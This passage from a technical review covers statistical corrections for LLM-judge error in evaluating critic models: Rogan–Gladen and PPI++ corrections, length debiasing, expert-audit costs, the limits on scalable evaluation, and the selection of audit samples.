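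The test assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on audited and unaudited cases. It keeps the chance of passing a model at or above the limit to about 5%. This figure is approximate because the proof includes an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail when the audit is very small or failures are rare. This restriction matters for controls, where false alarms are often rare.

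The experiments covered toxic-comment classifiers and a chatbot's unsafe answers. With a good judge, the test identified acceptable models more often than a test using only human labels. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than both. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their test shows which of the judge's error rates is causing problems. All the practical methods performed well below an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates.

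### Working with few expert rulings

When experts have audited only a few dozen cases, the estimated sensitivity and specificity can be far from their true values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this error by restricting both to 75% intervals calculated from the audit. Within those intervals, the method looks for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits both the audited and the unaudited cases. If the scorer caught 16 of 20 audited false alarms, for instance, the method would consider sensitivities of about 67% to 87%.

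This makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, it reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9%. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 40% more.

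The method assumes that the audited and unaudited cases are random samples of the same model's output. If a researcher fixes the scorer's error rates at the wrong values, for example by borrowing them from another study, more data will not remove the resulting bias. When false alarms occur on 10% of controls, a small mistake in the assumed specificity biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. Shen and colleagues tested one model at a time, so it is unclear how much the method would help in a comparison, where the biases in two models' estimates could cancel or add up.

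### Correcting for length without expert rulings

Removing a scorer's known preferences statistically would be cheaper, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cannot work from the scorer's comparisons alone. If a scorer favors long answers, for example, a researcher would add a length term to the model that turns its verdicts into a ranking, then subtract the effect.

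Suppose a judge usually prefers the longer of two critiques. Longer critiques may be better, or the judge may reward length. Adding any amount to the quality of every long critique and subtracting the same amount from the judge's assumed preference for length leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that the data contained no information about the split between quality and length preference, and that collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

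The usual correction therefore assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built a test in which this was true by padding answers with elaborate phrases that added no content. With the correction, five judges that favoured the padding found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the truly best answers. The correction had little or no effect on most of the stronger judges.

The same correction made results worse where length reflected quality. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores, the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which ranks seven answers to each prompt, it fell from 58% to 52%. Critiques probably resemble these cases, since the CriticGPT study found longer critiques caught more real bugs. Correcting a critic model's score for length could therefore remove credit for real bugs it caught.

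There are two ways to get the missing information. One is to check the corrected and uncorrected rankings against a few trusted comparisons, and use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% of answer sets. However, even with 40 comparisons, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time. The other way is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, like the rewritten critiques described earlier. Any consistent preference between the two must then come from the length or the padding.

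### When the corrections fail

#### Audited cases unlike the test cases

The Rogan–Gladen correction works when the test set has a different share of hits from the audit, but not when it has different kinds of hits. Suppose the audit covers numerical errors, on which the scorer has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while the test set contains conceptual errors, on which its sensitivity is only 75%. If a critic model finds 60% of the conceptual errors, its recorded rate is 47% both before and after correction. Prediction-powered inference would fail similarly, because the average difference between expert and scorer labels in the audit would be too small.

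Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the scorer's errors separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results. The same approach works for types of flaw, if each type has enough audited cases.

#### A changed scorer

Sensitivity and specificity depend on both the scorer and its prompt. When Feng and colleagues combined several prompts for one judge, it caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms than with either of two single prompts. Switching models can reverse the direction of an error. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares only its main title with the earlier trivia study, compared five judges on pairs of answers. Three favored longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favored shorter ones.

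A new scorer doesn't require new expert rulings. As Fiedler points out, the researcher can run it on the critiques that the experts have already judged and recalculate the correction. The researcher must also rescore the test set with the new scorer, because the new error rates don't apply to the old scorer's verdicts. A company may update a hosted model without notice, but rerunning part of the audit periodically should reveal larger changes.

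Adding a new critic model takes more expert work, because PPI++ requires expert rulings on that model's own critiques. Rogan–Gladen does too, unless the researcher has good evidence that the scorer's error rates are similar for the new model and the old ones.

Choosing a scorer on the same audited cases causes a subtler error. If a researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts, some of that agreement will be luck, so the scorer's true sensitivity and specificity will tend to be lower than those measured in the audit. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the scorer on a separate set of cases.

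#### Experts who are wrong

Both methods estimate the rate that the experts would have recorded if they had read every critique. If the experts misjudge 10% of critiques in each direction, Model A's true 60% becomes 58% and Model B's 55% becomes 54%. The models stay in the same order, but the lead shrinks from 5 points to 4. If the experts are stricter with one model, perhaps because they recognise its style, the corrected comparison will include that bias.

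The same error rate biases the measured rate far more on controls. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, experts who are wrong 10% of the time would record 14%, because most of their mistakes would be rejections of sound critiques. Auditing more cases would narrow the interval around 14% but would not remove the bias.

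## When expert adjudication is worth its cost

Every method for correcting scorer error relies on expert rulings, which cost far more than a scorer's verdicts. A researcher with a fixed budget has to decide how many rulings to buy and which critiques the experts should read.

### What a ruling costs

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of having six Rwandan clinicians and five language models rate answers to health workers' medical questions. They rated each answer on 11 criteria, such as whether it left out something important. A clinician earned about $9.17 per answer, while the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents, or 75 times less.

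The cheap model ratings were a poor substitute for the clinicians' ratings. Claude came closest, but its ratings were equivalent to the clinicians' on only four of the 11 criteria. A weighted jury of several models reached equivalence on five. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Most of the models were too lenient about irrelevant content but not about omissions. Scorers have similar trouble with bad objections. A scorer that answers a yes-or-no question using an answer key has an easier task than these models, which used five-point scales and a general rubric.

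The clinicians' reference ratings probably cost more than $9.17 per answer, because two clinicians rated each answer separately and then met under a supervisor to settle large differences. If both received that fee, each final rating cost at least $18.

The cost of expert adjudication varies widely between fields. Williams and colleagues put the cost of other recent benchmarks at $5 to $10 per query. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes five minutes of a medical specialist's time at $500 an hour, or about $42 per ruling. Jain and colleagues' annotators spent 200 hours on about 5,000 pieces of programming feedback, or under two and a half minutes each. Judging an objection to a research paper could easily take an hour if the expert has to run code.

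### What share of critiques experts should read

Survey statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. In two-phase sampling, they measure many cases with a cheap method and some of the same cases with an expensive one. Ahmed and Bonham, in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, apply it to biomass, for example. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best split for automated raters. If the researcher weights the scorer's verdicts as PPI++ does, their rule becomes:

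expert share = √[(scorer cost ÷ expert cost) × (1 − *ρ*²) ÷ *ρ*²]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the scorer's and the experts' verdicts. The cost of reaching a given precision, compared with using experts alone, is then:

relative cost = [√(1 − *ρ*²) + *ρ* × √(scorer cost ÷ expert cost)]²

The table applies both formulas at the Rwandan cost ratio of 75.

| Scorer | *ρ* | Experts read | Cost compared with experts alone |
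|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.95 | 1 in 26 | 18% |
| FLAWS, hits, agreed cases only | 0.93 | 1 in 22 | 23% |
| Good | 0.80 | 1 in 12 | 48% |
| Invented false-alarm scorer (100 controls) | 0.37 | 1 in 3 | 95% |

With the contested FLAWS cases included, *ρ* would be closer to 0.80 and the cost about twice as high.

Suppose experts alone would need to read 400 critiques, at a cost of $3,668. With a scorer at *ρ* = 0.80, the researcher would score about 1,920 critiques for $235 and have experts read 166 of them for $1,522. The total is about $1,760. A cheaper scorer would save little more, because even a free one would leave 36% of the original bill.

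The exact share of critiques that experts read matters less than the formula suggests. In this example, having them read 1 in 20 or 1 in 5 would still cost only 50% to 52% as much as using experts alone. This leeway helps because nobody knows *ρ* in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the quantities they need either from related data or from a pilot in which the expensive rater judges the first 200 cases. A pilot that size would exceed the 166 rulings in this example, so a small study would do better to start from an earlier audit of similar critic models.

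Their best-known test showed large savings but involved no human experts. They estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, using a small Gemma model as the cheap rater and the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts as the expensive one. The method reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone.

#### When documents cost money too

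The rule assumes that each extra critique costs only what it takes to score it. In a seeded-flaw test, each extra critique may also require an extra document, and someone has to plant the flaw and write the answer key. Suppose this costs $5 per document. With one critic model and *ρ* = 0.80, experts should then read 56% of the critiques, and the study costs only 7% less than an expert-only one.

If ten critic models review every document, the $5 comes to 50 cents per critique. Experts should then read about one critique in five, and the study costs 62% as much as one without a scorer. A scorer therefore saves more in a large comparison than in a test of a single model.

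### A limit on what a scorer can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that some judges can never save more than half of the expert labels. The limit holds under these conditions:

- Each case has a yes-or-no true score and a yes-or-no judge verdict.
- The researcher draws the cases at random and uses an unbiased estimate.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task.

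Under the third condition, *ρ*² is at most 0.5. One expert label combined with unlimited judge verdicts is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) expert labels used alone, which in this case is at most two.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, *ρ*², is still only 0.44, so each expert label combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 1.8 expert labels alone.

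In tests on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found values above two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They used models from 2024, but the proof depends on how capable the judge is relative to the model it evaluates, not in absolute terms.

#### Whether an answer key escapes the limit

The proof also works if "yes" and "no" are swapped, because the correlation stays the same. The limit therefore applies to any scorer that agrees with the experts no more often than a program that always gives the more common verdict. This condition is easy to check for the scorers described earlier.

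| Verdicts | Scorer agrees with experts | Always giving the common verdict | Most that one expert ruling can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, FLAWS (agreed cases) | 97% | 75% | 7.3 |
| Hits, Pradhan and Goley | 95% | 56% | 5.4 |
| Invalid feedback, typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study | 91% | 92% | 1.1 |
| False alarms, 100 invented controls | 94% | 95% | 1.2 |

The limit does not apply to either hit scorer. Dorner and colleagues allow for exceptions when judging is much easier than the task itself, and an answer key makes it much easier. The other two judges had no key to the flaws they were ruling on, so the limit applies to them, and they do much worse than the best result it allows.

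A scorer with an answer key can save much expert time only while the seeded flaws remain difficult for critic models to find. In Rust's clinical trial study, the best critic model named 96% of the seeded flaws. A program that always recorded a hit would be right 96% of the time for that model, so the limit would apply to a scorer with 95% agreement, even with an answer key.

The scorer would need to be extremely accurate on controls. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from 2 to 2 ÷ *ε*. If the evaluated model raises false alarms on 5% of controls, the scorer would have to be wrong on no more than 1% of them for the limit to reach ten.

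#### A larger test in October 2026

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured these savings with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key, which gave 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. Using the judge would have saved human labels in only six of them. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it would have saved none.

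Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, reduced the number of labels by about 31%.

This poor result is partly due to the method. Choi and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction. A researcher using PPI++ with the best weight would have lost nothing on the other 50 pairs except the price of the verdicts. But the calculation leaves out the human work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure the judge's errors, so the six successful pairs look better than they would in practice.

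Choi and colleagues also calculated how expensive a human label must be before each of the six judges pays for itself. The break-even prices were $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At the Rwandan rate of $9.17, five of the six would pay for themselves.

### When to buy more rulings

Researchers need more expert rulings to detect a smaller gap between two critic models. Model A and Model B from the earlier examples have true hit rates of 60% and 55%. Experts working alone would need to judge about 1,530 critiques per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. With PPI++ and unlimited scored critiques, they would need to judge about 525 per model, at a total cost of $9,600. If B's true rate were 45%, 60 rulings per model would be enough with PPI++, at a total cost of about $1,100. These figures assume that the models review different documents, and they would usually be lower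 if both models reviewed the same ones.

Whether detecting a five-point difference is worth $9,600 depends on how people will use the result. A hospital choosing between two models at the same price could accept the uncertainty, but a developer deciding whether a training method makes models less candid might pay to reduce it.

Researchers can do this calculation before hiring anyone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package. It also warns that treating a model's predictions as true labels leads to samples that are too small. *The Mixed Subjects Design*, by Broska, Howes and van Loon, offers a similar analysis for experiments that combine human participants with predictions of their behaviour.

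Experts also need to rule on more critiques when the critic models write in different styles. Model A hedges and Model B writes blunt lists, and the scorer's sensitivity is 80% for one and 95% for the other. An audit needs about 72 real hits from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Since only 55% to 60% of critiques contain a hit, experts would have to read 120 to 130 random critiques per model, for about $2,300 in total. A smaller first audit seems reasonable if two critic models use the same layout and a similar tone, but the researcher still has to check each model separately.

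For controls, it may be best to have experts rule on every critique, which is simpler than sampling. For the hypothetical false-alarm scorer, the budget rule is expected to save only 5%, or about $46 of the $917 it would cost to have experts read all 100 controls. Experts can skip critiques that make no objection, provided somebody has checked that the program identifying those critiques is reliable.

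#### After a change of scorer

The old expert rulings remain usable after a change of scorer, and new ones are most informative where the verdicts have changed. Suppose a researcher reruns 1,000 critiques through the new scorer for $122, and 60 verdicts change. Experts can rule on those 60 for about $550, which shows exactly how many errors the new scorer has removed and how many it has added. The other 940 verdicts are unchanged, so both scorers make the same errors there. If all 60 changed from "no hit" to "hit" and the experts find 45 real hits among them, the new scorer has corrected 45 errors and made 15 new ones.

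This works only if the researcher has kept the critiques and can still reach suitable experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, points out that an organisation loses access to its experts over time, so adding newer models becomes harder even if money is available. A different panel might also rule differently. It is therefore worth buying some extra rulings while the panel is together, especially on cases likely to be difficult for future scorers.

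### When a small audit is enough

Some leads are too large for scorer error to overturn. Each wrong verdict changes a model's count by one, so a scorer that disagrees with the experts on 5% of a model's critiques can shift that model's hit rate by at most five points. A lead measured by the scorer therefore holds if it exceeds the sum of the scorer's disagreement rates on the two models. Dorner and colleagues prove the corresponding result for leads in true scores, and conclude that ranking models a few points apart could require more than 99% agreement.

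Suppose one critic model has a recorded hit rate of 85% and another 45%, and experts find no scoring errors in 20 random critiques from each. The true disagreement rate could be as high as 14% for each model, but even in the worst case this would narrow the 40-point gap by only 28 points. The audit costs $367. More rulings on the same critiques would not remove the sampling error in the documents.

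The same audit would be of little use for comparing the top two models in Rust's study, which scored 96% and 94%. Ruling out a reversal this way would require a disagreement rate below about 1% for each model. Showing that takes roughly 300 error-free rulings per model, which would cost $5,500 in total, and with one or two errors a reversal could no longer be ruled out. Reporting the two models as tied would be cheaper and probably more accurate.

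Another way to save money is to rely on results that don't need the scorer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint pointed at a marked passage, and no human audited its decisions. The paper tells readers to give weight to its other results, which come from existing labels and automatic checkers. This is sensible on a small budget if such results exist, but they rarely do for objections to controls.

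### Choosing which critiques experts read

Random selection is the simplest method, but the scorer will have judged most randomly chosen critiques correctly. Researchers can try to find more errors by sending experts the critiques on which the scorer is least confident, or those on which two scorers disagree. Both of these approaches distort the results unless researchers correct for the selection.

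Suppose a scorer gives low-confidence scores to 2,000 of 10,000 critiques, and 30% of those scores are wrong. It gives high-confidence scores to the other 8,000, and 5% of those are wrong. The scorer therefore makes 1,000 errors, an error rate of 10%. If experts read only critiques from the low-confidence group, they will find an error rate of 30% and miss the 400 errors in the high-confidence group.

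If experts read 60 unsure critiques and 40 confident ones, they can expect to find 18 errors in the unsure group and two in the confident group, or 20% of the sample. Each unsure critique represents 33.3 critiques in the full set, and each confident one represents 200. Weighting the errors by these numbers gives 600 + 400 = 1,000, the correct total. But this estimate depends heavily on the two errors in the confident group, and finding three instead of two would raise it by 200.

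| How the 100 critiques are chosen | Unsure | Confident | 95% margin on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 20 | About 80 | ±5.9 points |
| Mostly low confidence | 60 | 40 | ±5.9 points |
| Best split | 35 | 65 | ±5.2 points |
| Only low confidence | 100 | 0 | No valid estimate |

Heavy targeting does no better here than a random sample, and the best split does only modestly better. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found that targeting helped little on data where the cheap rater's uncertainty was similar across cases. Their optimal rule samples each case with probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, so a case with four times that error is twice as likely to be selected.

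*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) extends this rule to cases that differ in importance and in how much expert time they take. A ruling is worth most when the case has a large effect on the final estimate, the model cannot predict the label, and the expert can judge it quickly. An objection that takes an hour to check should be half as likely to be selected as an equally uncertain one that takes 15 minutes. The researcher then divides each correction by the case's chance of selection, which keeps the final estimate unbiased even if the uncertainty estimates are poor.

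Choi and colleagues show that dividing rulings equally between confidence groups can make accuracy estimates worse. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 4.6 points under equal division and 2.5 points when each group's share was proportional to its size. The ideal split, which requires knowing the answers in advance, had an error of 2.4 points. Most answers had high confidence, so equal division assigned too many labels to tiny groups.

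#### Disagreement between scorers

Running a second scorer costs a few cents per critique. If the two scorers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. In Williams and colleagues' study, the models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.53) far more than with the clinicians (0.22). Nearly all the models gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians did not. A researcher who sent only disagreements to the clinicians would have missed almost all of these errors.

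Targeting also requires some rulings to learn from. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tests ways of allocating a limited number of human reviews when several AI readers disagree about administrative texts. In one comparison, people reviewed a first batch chosen by the money at stake, then a second chosen by both the money and the AI readers' uncertainty. With only 50 reviews in total, putting a quarter of them in the first batch gave a much less precise result than putting half there. With 100 or more, the smaller first batch did slightly better.

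#### Metric Match

Unell and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is how to estimate a judge's agreement with people from very few human ratings. Their method, Metric Match, works as follows:

1. The judge and several other language models rate every case.
2. A program calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the human raters can afford.
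4. It picks the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the full-set figure.
5. People rate that subset, and the researcher calculates the judge's agreement with them.

The subset is meant to be typical, so that the few human ratings don't come from an unusually easy or difficult batch.

Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It needed 32.5% fewer ratings for the same accuracy. In a medical example, it did as well with 25 ratings as random selection did with 50, which saves $1,041.67 at $500 an hour.

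But a researcher runs an audit only once, and in single trials Metric Match beat random selection 53.8% of the time. The advantage was largest with five or ten ratings and had almost disappeared by 50. Critique validations usually need more than 50 rulings, so the method suits a quick pilot better than a full audit.

Unell and colleagues tested correlation-type measures on graded scales, whereas comparing critic models requires hit and false-alarm rates. They accept some bias in return for a smaller typical error. The chosen subset isn't a simple random sample, and the chance of selecting each case is hard to calculate, so a researcher can't reweight the subset in the usual way before correcting a hit rate. If the other models share the scorer's blind spot, matching their ratings won't reveal it either.

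For most critique studies, selecting critiques at random within groups is still the best default. The scorer's confidence can define some of the groups, as long as every critique has a known chance of reaching an expert and a substantial share of the expert rulings are on verdicts the scorer was confident in.
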